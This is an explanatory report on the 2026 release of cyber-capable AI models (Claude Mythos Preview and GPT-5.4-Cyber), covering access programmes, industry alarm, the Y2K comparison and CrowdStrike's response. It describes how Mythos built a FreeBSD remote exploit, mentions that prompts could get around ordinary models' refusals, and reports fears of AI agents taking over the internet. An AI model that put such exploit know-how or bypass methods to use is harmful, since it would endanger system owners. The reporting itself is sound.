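# Reactions to GPT-5.4-Cyber and Claude Mythos: the spring 2026 debate over dual-use cyber models

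## What OpenAI and Anthropic released in spring 2026, and who could use it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later. Both are AI models that can find flaws in software and help to exploit them, and both companies limited access to approved users. Anthropic chose about fifty organisations for a programme called Project Glasswing, while OpenAI took applications through a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC).

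Newspapers, security vendors, banks, governments and people who find and fix software flaws professionally disagreed in April and May over how dangerous models like Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber were, and whether restricting them would help defenders. Mythos Preview was a new and more capable general model, while GPT-5.4-Cyber was an existing model that OpenAI had retrained to refuse fewer security requests. Coverage often presented them as competing versions of the same thing despite this difference.

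### A flaw in FreeBSD, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner did not intend. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes in detail one that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers. When a FreeBSD machine shares files over a network, it has to check who is asking for them. It copies part of the incoming message into an area of memory that holds 96 bytes, but the only length check allows up to 400. A message that is too long can therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of adjacent memory, which contains, among other things, the address of the instruction the machine should run next. The sender can choose those bytes and so control what the machine runs next.

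An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Mythos Preview wrote one for FreeBSD with no human help after the initial request. The exploit chains together fragments of code already in the operating system to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. The chain is more than 1,000 bytes long, but one message can hold only 200, so the model split it across six messages. Five place the pieces in memory, and the last runs them. The attacker can then log in from anywhere on the internet with complete control of the server.

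The flaw had been in FreeBSD for 17 years. Until the developers learned of it, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and has not yet fixed. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only those who install it, and many people install late. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses "N-day" for a vulnerability that is public but still unpatched on some machines, and "patch gap" for the period in which attackers can exploit it on those machines. The paper adds that the patch itself helps attackers by pointing them to the flaw.

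The FreeBSD case also shows why one skill serves both attack and defence. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the overflow as harmless if they had only read the source code (the text that programmers write), because operating systems usually place a check value beside such an area of memory and halt if the value changes. Here the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, had left out the check value because of the way a programmer had declared the memory. Carlini and colleagues discovered this only when they tried to write an exploit. A defender with hundreds of suspected flaws has to know which ones an attacker could use, and building the attack is often the surest way to find out.

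Users' requests have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Refusing the request stops both, and OpenAI conceded that earlier restrictions had hindered honest work. A dual-use cyber model is one whose skill at finding and exploiting flaws can be used for defense or attack.

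### From the March leak to GPT-5.5-Cyber

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 26 | *Fortune* reports on a leaked draft in which Anthropic describes Claude Mythos |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| April 14 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber and new tiers of TAC |
| May 7 | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The software behind the company's blog made every upload public unless someone changed a setting, and Anthropic attributed the lapse to "human error". In a draft announcement among the files, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber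 capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond.

The draft already contained the idea behind Project Glasswing, which was to give selected organisations early access to the model so that they had a head start in strengthening their own code. In this debate, a head start is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and the day attackers can get it too. Anthropic confirmed to Nolan that it was testing a "general purpose model" with advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. Anthropic's warning was in circulation twelve days before the company published any results to support it.

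### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at patching. If they are right, any company that trains a good enough programming model may produce one with the same skill, whether it intends to or not.

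Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

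Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, puts the haul at thousands of zero-days, some of them in every major operating system and every major web browser. It picks out three cases:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to handle video, sat in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.
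- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine.

These differ considerably in severity. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The Linux attack requires an account on the machine. The model also found flaws in Linux that it could not exploit remotely, even after several thousand scans. The FreeBSD exploit is the most alarming case that Anthropic could describe in full.

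Anthropic could describe very few of the vulnerabilities, because more than 99% had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of its reports that would let it prove later that it had them in April. To assess severity, contractors checked a sample of 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this sample to more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities, a total that outsiders could not check in April, and acknowledged that they could not be certain of the ratings.

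Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it kept the model from general release "largely" because of its cyber skills. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require this decision.

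Anthropic provided access through Project Glasswing instead of a general release. Its eleven launch partners were Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, the source of the "about 40" in many news reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, counts roughly 50 initial partners and announces about 150 more in over 15 countries.

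The terms limited the partners to cybersecurity work. They could scan their own systems and open-source software (whose code anyone may read and reuse), test compiled programs, and stage simulated attacks on their own defences. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, though it hoped to offer models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

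### GPT-5.4-Cyber

OpenAI built GPT-5.4-Cyber from GPT-5.4, its flagship model, which was already available to the public. AI companies train their models to refuse requests that look dangerous, and they run automatic monitors that catch some of what gets through. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4, or trained the finished model further for a particular purpose, so that it would refuse fewer such requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the new version has a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work, and the company calls it "cyber-permissive".

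OpenAI also advertised one new ability in GPT-5.4-Cyber, binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled machine instructions. Much commercial software and most malware is distributed without source code, so people need this technique to check whether a suspicious file is malicious or a program they bought has flaws. Carlini and colleagues had reported the week before that Mythos Preview could do it too, so the feature distinguishes GPT-5.4-Cyber more from the ordinary GPT-5.4 than from Anthropic's model.

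Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI named no vulnerabilities that its model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, had found. OpenAI said in its announcement that more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities had been fixed, but that figure refers to Codex Security, a separate product that scans code and proposes repairs.

### How Trusted Access for Cyber sorts its users

OpenAI started TAC on February 5 and added tiers to it when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber. Customers outside the programme get the standard model with the standard safeguards.

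Individuals enter the programme by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new clients, and signals about the health of the applicant's device. Businesses go through their OpenAI representative instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). Applicants who pass this stage get OpenAI's existing models with fewer interruptions on dual-use work, such as teaching security or researching vulnerabilities, but they do not get GPT-5.4-Cyber.

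Members who want a higher tier must apply for it and authenticate themselves further as defenders. Only customers in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI first offered to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the last step used a separate Google form, and the process did not feel "particularly different" to him from Project Glasswing.

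The numbers also support his point, though he did not put it in those terms. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 40 or so organisations with OpenAI's plan for thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Those thousands were a target for all of TAC, including tiers that offer only ordinary models with fewer refusals. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* puts the first group of users at a few hundred. OpenAI clearly meant to open its programme to more users than Anthropic did, but on launch day the gap in access between GPT-5.4-Cyber and Claude Mythos was much smaller than Axios' figures suggest.

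OpenAI still supervises approved users. It warned that access to its permissive models might come with limits on uses it cannot see, such as those under zero data retention, where it keeps no record of a customer's prompts and answers. It had the same concern about customers who use its models through another company's platform, where it may not know who the user is or what the request is for. This kind of vetting depends on being able to notice when a vetted person misbehaves.

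At every tier, OpenAI prohibits activities such as stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorisation. By June, OpenAI had stated in its help pages that members could not resell their access or build it into products for customers, and that approval was never automatic. OpenAI still runs the scheme, now called Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red.

OpenAI published its first list of participants two days after the launch, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The 17 names are mostly large banks and security or technology firms. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Project Glasswing, so some of the best-equipped defenders were in both programmes within ten days.

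Government access was less consistent. On April 14 OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies, but by April 16 it had given the model to two government bodies for evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The following week it was briefing members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on how to sign up, as Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards, but the National Security Agency was testing Mythos Preview anyway.

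### A more capable model and a more permissive one

The press paired the releases from the start. Reuters ran the headline *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival's announcement of AI model* (2026), and Willison called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". The pairing may well be right about the timing, but it is misleading about the technology.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which by the company's account was far more skilled than any of its public models. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber but kept GPT-5.4 available to the public, even though it had classed that model as "high" in cyber capability under its internal risk rules. The restricted version differed mainly in refusing fewer requests, although OpenAI also described it as fine-tuned for "additional cyber capabilities". The risks are therefore different. The main worry with Mythos Preview is that someone steals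 the model or builds another like it. With GPT-5.4-Cyber, an attacker might also use prompts to get around the ordinary GPT-5.4's refusals and obtain much of the same help.

OpenAI was more explicit about this on May 7, when it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. The general model, GPT-5.5, had come out two weeks earlier. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that the new variant is "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that the preview is not intended to add much capability. It recommends the ordinary GPT-5.5, with TAC approval, as the starting point for most security teams.

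The same announcement uses an example to show what each level of access permits. A user asks for an exploit for a published vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 declines and suggests safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with TAC approval writes the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks to test the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 with TAC approval declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack. OpenAI reserves this last level for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which a company authorises people to attack its own systems. From June 1, it required individual users of its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant login methods.

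Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two ideas. The headline's "Mythos rival" is the more permissive version for vetted defenders. But the article cites testing of GPT-5.5, which the public already had with its standard safeguards. That testing found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs.

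## Fears of a broken internet and CrowdStrike's comparison with Y2K

The most alarming predictions of April 2026 were about Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber added to existing fears. According to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Mythos had caused "consternation", especially in banking, and OpenAI's model bore out an Anthropic co-founder's warning that other powerful hacking models would soon follow.

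### Who predicted a broken internet

That fear can be summed up as a worry that such models could "break the internet", though those exact words are hard to trace to any named writer that spring. The closest match is the headline *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of more powerful AI. In the week of the launch, PauseAI wrote that Mythos Preview was the first model to pose a credible risk of "civilisational catastrophe" if released openly. Anthropic had just announced that it would not release the model openly, so PauseAI was warning about what might happen later.

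Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered a more careful version in *The New York Times* on April 15. In *It's the End of the Internet as We Know It*, Krikorian (2026) wrote that "broad swaths of the internet could become unusable". He had in mind streaming platforms, online banking and search engines. He was writing about a whole class of models and expected their capabilities to spread. Anthropic's own researchers thought other labs were six to 18 months from building something comparable to Mythos Preview.

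The BBC's science magazine, Science Focus, chose the most dramatic wording. Its headline, *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse*, goes on to warn that there may be only months to stop it. The article itself is much calmer and includes the views of sceptics who thought Mythos Preview was only a modest advance.

Krikorian and Science Focus were both thinking of human attackers with AI tools, and hardly anyone's alarm in April depended on the idea of AI agents taking over the internet. By September the fear had changed. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

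### The argument, from hidden flaws to unusable websites

Some of the alarm came before any results. On March 29, nine days before the launch, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. One person briefed on the coming models thought such an attack could happen that year. Axios did not name its sources, and the central claim came from the company that had built the model, so the article is better evidence of what officials were hearing than of what Mythos could do.

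Krikorian, Axios and Science Focus each give part of the fuller argument, which starts from the claim that most software contains undiscovered flaws. Mythos Preview's results support this claim well. It found old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and both projects said they had fixed them, so at least those flaws were real. Programmers less careful than OpenBSD's have presumably left more flaws in their code.

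Such flaws did limited harm as long as finding them took rare skill. Krikorian says two kinds of scarcity kept the internet "safe enough". Writing software was hard, so the people who did it were few, trained and careful. Finding bugs was hard too, so the worst ones stayed hidden, sometimes for decades. He calls the result a détente. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, gave much the same history in an interview for CRN's *How CrowdStrike Is Helping The Industry To Withstand AI-Driven Vulnerability Deluge*. He said people used to discover vulnerabilities slowly enough for existing defences to cope, because each one took a lot of work.

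Krikorian argues that AI ends both scarcities at once. With vibe coding, a shop owner can now describe the inventory system she wants and get working software, often without anyone checking its security. Meanwhile, models are taking over the search for flaws. As evidence, he cited results from Firefox, his own company's browser. Anthropic's previous model turned an already discovered Firefox bug into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded nearly every time.

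Axios wrote that one attacker with enough computing power could run a campaign that used to need a team. Its one precedent was a case Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling 80–90% of the tactical work. That is worrying, but a state-sponsored group already has skilled people, so the case is stronger evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it turns novices into experts.

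Most software products include open-source components, so an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular component may be able to exploit it in every product that uses it. Volunteers maintain FFmpeg on a small budget, and OpenBSD, which runs firewalls and gateways on sensitive networks, depends on donations. Krikorian gives the example of a programmer who has spent 20 years patching critical code in his spare time, has no security team, and had no access to Mythos Preview in April.

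The last step in the argument for a broken internet is that repairs arrive more slowly than attacks. Fortune (2026) quoted Tal Kollender, a former hacker who founded the security firm Remedio, calling a tool like Mythos an "incredibly expensive alarm" because finding risks faster than anyone can fix them does not make a company safer. Repair is slow because staff have to file tickets, patch systems one at a time, work out how everything is connected and avoid disrupting the business. *CrowdStrike CEO warns AI will trigger explosion of cyber attacks* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), published the day after Anthropic's announcement, reported that George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder and chief executive, expected more attacks and less time to patch.

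CrowdStrike put numbers to this on April 20. CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI Is Collapsing the Exploit Window. Here’s How Defenders Must Respond* (2026) argues that defenders used to have some time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation, and that in some cases this delay is now close to zero. It cites the company's annual threat report, and the figures vary in how much they help:

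- The number of zero-days that attackers exploited before public disclosure rose by 42% in a year. This bears directly on the argument.
- The fastest "breakout time" was 27 seconds. This is the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to others, and it has little to do with how fast anyone can exploit a new flaw.
- Attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89%. Science Focus gives the same percentage for AI-enabled attacks in 2025, but attributes the rise largely to better phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or bank details.

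All three predate the launch of Mythos Preview, so they describe a trend that was already under way.

How soon the danger would arrive depended on who else got the capability. Science Focus was mainly worried about open-weight models (which it calls open-source), because anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can later withdraw access. It cited an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that these models were about six months behind the best closed ones, and concluded that a criminal might have the equivalent of Mythos Preview in less than a year. Even CrowdStrike's president, Mike Sentonas, told business partners in May that fears of attackers getting such capabilities virtually overnight were unfounded, as CRN's *CrowdStrike President* reported, though he also told them to prepare their customers for a surge.

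Krikorian's argument is weakest where it moves from many attacks to a broken internet. He lists stolen customer data, hijacked accounts, hospitals shut down by ransomware and foreign spies in government networks. These are serious but separate failures, and he does not explain how together they would make large parts of the internet unusable. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Science Focus that crashing the internet is "not very useful" to most attackers, and he expected targeted attacks for money. Criminals need working banks and websites to steal from. Bentley did think that some states would use the technology against other countries, and a state might want disruption for its own sake. The argument gives good reason to expect more break-ins, but much less reason to expect a collapse.

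The closest thing to a collapse in recent years came in July 2024, when CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty software update. The update hit about 8.5 million computers, according to ASIS International's *CrowdStrike Software Glitch Affected 8.5 Million Computers, Hampering Travel, Healthcare, and More*, and airlines cancelled more than 3,400 US flights. Ortutay recalls that it also disrupted hospitals and knocked out some financial companies and news outlets. The outage supports Krikorian's point about shared software, since one fault in a widely installed program reached millions of computers at once. It also makes the obvious remedy of rushing out patches look riskier, because a company that does so every day has more chances to send out a bad one.

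Krikorian wanted every company that ships open-source code to help pay for its upkeep, AI firms to lend engineers and give maintainers access to their best tools, and the makers of vibe-coding products to build security in by default. He credited Anthropic for its $4 million in donations, which he said was more than anyone else in the industry had done. Mozilla develops open-source software and could expect to benefit from these changes.

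### Y2K as a precedent

The Y2K (year 2000) problem arose because many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory. In 2000, they might read "00" as 1900 and make errors in anything that depended on dates, such as interest payments or expiry dates. Engineers saw the problem coming, and companies and governments spent heavily in the late 1990s to find and correct the affected code. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

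People still disagree about what that outcome means. Oreskovic (2024) observed in *Fortune* that most people remember Y2K as an irrational panic. According to an article from ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, the effects might have been much worse without the corrections. A comparison with Y2K can therefore suggest either a huge repair effort that worked or a scare that made money for consultants, but those who used it in 2026 clearly meant the repair effort.

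Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos won’t solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) made the comparison before CrowdStrike did, calling the situation "almost reminiscent of Y2K" on April 8, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Semafor argued that, unlike with Y2K, cyber defences had already collapsed. It said that AI-assisted coding was making them worse and that the governments best placed to help were also using software flaws to spy. Semafor doubted that Mythos would be the wake-up call the world needed, because the US seemed about to cut spending on cyber defence again. Two days later, the technologist Dash (2026) wrote in *Y2K 2.0* that vulnerabilities that would recently have been the biggest of their year were now appearing almost daily.

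The earliest dated use of the Y2K comparison at CrowdStrike appears to be Bernard's, in his CRN interview of April 24. He said companies used to install patches once a month, on what the industry calls Patch Tuesday, and would now have to do it all the time. "It's the Y2K moment of our time in security," he said. Kurtz also made the comparison. CEOInterviews' *George Kurtz on cybersecurity strategy*, which draws on transcripts of his public appearances, attributes the words "security Y2K moment" to him in connection with the company's new repair programme, but gives no date or occasion.

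The comparison works best for the amount of labour. In both cases organisations had to repair, in bulk, old code that seemed to be working. Bernard predicted more patching in the following six to 12 months "than has ever been done on planet Earth before". In both cases boards also have to pay for work whose success nobody will notice, which is probably why the analogy appeals to people who have to persuade them.

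The Y2K comparison works less well for timing. Jonathan Blessing, the BBC's Y2K coordinator for the Americas, spent months preparing systems for a single night. He writes in *Every Day is Y2K* that AI of the Mythos class "does not offer a date. It offers a condition." He expects each new model to find more flaws than the last, whereas a company in 1999 could set a budget, finish the work and stop. Everyone could also see on January 1 what had broken and judge the forecasts by it, but warnings about AI-driven attacks have no set date on which they can be seen to fail.

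Y2K was simpler to fix because programmers in the 1990s knew which fault they were looking for and could test a corrected system by setting its clock forward. AI models find memory errors, logic errors, bad settings and combinations of minor flaws, and each needs its own fix. Bernard conceded that companies would be unable to patch some of their software and would have to protect it in other ways.

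Y2K also had no adversary, whereas attackers can seek out companies that are behind with their repairs and study a patch to learn where the flaw was. Kurtz himself told CNBC that you could remove every vulnerability in the world and "you would still have break-ins", because thieves steal passwords and log in. Correcting a program's dates ended its Y2K problem, but by Kurtz's account a company with perfectly patched software would still need the kind of protection CrowdStrike sells.

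In one way, though, Y2K was more frightening than AI-driven attacks, because the date change would have hit every unrepaired system in the world within a day. Attackers have to choose targets, and most of them want something from each one. A sudden, general failure is therefore less likely with AI-driven attacks than it would have been with Y2K if nobody had fixed anything, which is another reason to doubt the headlines about collapse.

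### Project QuiltWorks and the 45 million vulnerabilities

CrowdStrike responded on April 23 by announcing Project QuiltWorks, which it described as an industry-wide coalition to find, rank and repair the vulnerabilities that AI models were discovering (CrowdStrike, 2026). The first members were the consulting and services firms Accenture, EY, IBM Cybersecurity Services and Kroll, along with OpenAI. Eight more joined on May 5: Armadin, Cognizant, HCLTech, Infosys, KPMG, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro.

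The customer buys a renewable 12-month subscription called the Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service. Experts first review the customer's security programme, and AI models then scan its applications and code. Specialists who imitate attackers rank the results by how easily someone could exploit them, and the consultants guide the repairs. The customer's board also gets regular reports. According to Bernard, all the partners use Falcon, CrowdStrike's security platform. None of CrowdStrike's main competitors was on either list of members, so "industry-wide" overstates the range of companies involved.

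CrowdStrike had access to Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner, but Bernard said the programme's rules prevented the company from using it in QuiltWorks. The service instead ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold to the public, and on OpenAI's models. Bernard said customers did not need Mythos to start preparing, because the differences between models had become minor and the harness now mattered more. A harness is the software around a model that chooses what code it reads, gives it tools and checks its findings. Bernard may have been right, but CrowdStrike also had a commercial interest in this view because it could not use Mythos Preview in the product it was selling.

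Bernard told CRN that one of the partners had told him it used QuiltWorks to find 45 million vulnerabilities at a Fortune 100 healthcare company. On May 5 CrowdStrike (2026) gave the figure as "nearly 45 million", identified the company as an EY customer, and added that the search had taken hours and that many of the flaws had gone undetected for years.

The figure can hardly mean 45 million different flaws. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities in software worldwide has only a few hundred thousand entries, and Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview found thousands of new ones. Bernard gave some hints about what the count included, saying that the partner had combined AI models with Falcon Spotlight, CrowdStrike's vulnerability scanner, and had looked at all the applications it runs as well as the ones it wrote itself.

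Scanners of this kind generally count a flaw once for every machine that has it. A company with 100,000 computers and 450 known flaws on each would reach 45 million, and many of those flaws would already have patches. CrowdStrike published no breakdown, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the speed of the scan. A scanner can compare installed software with a list of known flaws very quickly, while a model has to read and test code to find new ones.

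CrowdStrike presented the result as proof of the power of AI-driven discovery, but readers can't judge that claim because the company didn't say how many of the 45 million the AI models had found, how many were new or how many an attacker could reach. In its own April 20 article, CrowdStrike had argued that companies should stop asking how many vulnerabilities exist and ask which ones someone could use against them, and the 45 million figure is close to useless by that standard.

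### What CrowdStrike gained, and why that does not settle the matter

Some CrowdStrike investors first took Mythos as bad news and sold their shares after the March leak, because they thought companies would need fewer security products if AI could find flaws automatically. *Jim Cramer Says People Who Sold CrowdStrike on AI Fear* (South, 2026) describes the sell-off and the television commentator Jim Cramer's reply that AI would help the company. In April, CrowdStrike therefore wanted customers to see the danger as urgent and investors to believe that the danger would increase demand for its products. Bernard told CRN that the new models had "done one thing: Drive demand."

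CrowdStrike's accounts support him, at least in part. In the quarter that ended on April 30, CrowdStrike (2026) added $256 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions), 32% more than a year earlier, and Kurtz called it "the Mythos moment". The company added $333 million in the next quarter, up 51%, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* (2026), and its shares rose by more than 20% after it announced the results. In the quarter to October 31 it added $419.2 million, up 58%, according to its filing with US regulators, as summarised in secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). CrowdStrike raised its forecast for the year's growth in new recurring revenue each time, and by November it expected 45%.

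It is unclear how much of this growth Mythos caused. CrowdStrike (2025) had reported an increase of 73% for the quarter to October 2025, months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model. The 2024 outage probably inflated that figure, because it came just before the quarter used for comparison. Still, the business was already growing quickly. SiliconANGLE's analysts thought Mythos had sped up this growth, but they also credited other products, a flexible licensing scheme and customers won from competitors.

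QuiltWorks had nearly $400 million of possible contracts in its pipeline by August. Kurtz called securing companies' use of AI "the largest market opportunity in our history" in IT Pro's *'The threat landscape is moving so quickly'*.

CrowdStrike's executives thus had an incentive to talk of a Y2K moment whether or not there was one, so their word is weak evidence, though the claim may still be true. Security companies also see far more attacks than most outsiders do, and ignoring everyone with something to sell would exclude many of the best-informed people. ShiftMag's *Claude Mythos Opens The Cybersecurity Pandora’s box* weighs both points well. It accuses Anthropic of "doom marketing" and recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2, a model that anyone can now train for under $100. But it also points out that marketing can be true and that open-source developers were receiving more security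 reports. Kroll, which earns money from QuiltWorks, similarly conceded in *Project QuiltWorks and the Next Phase of Threat Exposure Management* that some of the talk was "marketing hype", but maintained that AI really was making vulnerabilities faster and cheaper to find.

Semafor and Dash had compared Mythos with Y2K before CrowdStrike did, and neither was selling a fix. CrowdStrike's forecast of a flood of patches looked sound by July, when Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, said in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that "the bug apocalypse has fully descended upon us." Trend Micro sells security too, but the US government had also just begun accepting reports at a new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI.

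In May Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, predicted "an absolute bloodbath" in Cyber Daily's *Q&A with Adam Meyers* (2026). CrowdStrike's sales are evidence that customers were worried, but they cannot confirm his forecast of attacks. A security chief at a large financial firm told researchers in June that Mythos had changed his company's strategy because of this worry. Whether the worry was justified depends on what attackers went on to do.

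## Why banks, regulators and governments treated the models as urgent

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the heads of several of the largest US banks were at the Treasury in Washington to hear about the model's risks. Over the next seven weeks, authorities in Canada, Britain, South Korea and the euro area called in banks in their jurisdictions.

### The Treasury meeting of April 7

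Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the meeting at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the fullest account, names five of the chief executives they called in: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, could not attend. Regulators class all six banks as systemically important, meaning that trouble at any one could threaten the wider financial system.

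People familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives much the same account from Reuters' sources. Neither report mentions a specific threat to a bank, a demonstration of the model or an order to take particular steps. None of Anthropic's published examples involved banks' own systems. The closest was a browser attack that could let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

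Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said that the two had "convened the largest banks to discuss Mythos", according to GARP, an association of risk managers. A Treasury spokesman told CBS News (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*) about a White House taskforce and plans for more meetings with regulators and institutions, but did not describe this one. The bankers' names, the details of what they heard and Dimon's absence come from unnamed sources.

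Headlines said that Bessent had "summoned" the bankers, but Hassett said they were in town for other meetings that day, so Bessent brought them over to the Treasury. Some of Bloomberg's sources still thought Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the whole financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's legal fight with Anthropic. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, which would explain how the meeting could take place on launch day. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks feared an outage in the systems that carry money between them, and that this fear helped draw Bessent in.

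Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, and its announcement included no such condition.

### Why banks are a special case

Most rules that protect banks deal with financial losses. Regulators make banks hold capital, a cushion of their owners' funds, partly to cover operational risks such as cyberattacks. Capital can cover the losses from an attack, but it cannot restart a payment system. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, made this point in a May 13 interview, *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (ECB, 2026), when he said "strong financials are not enough".

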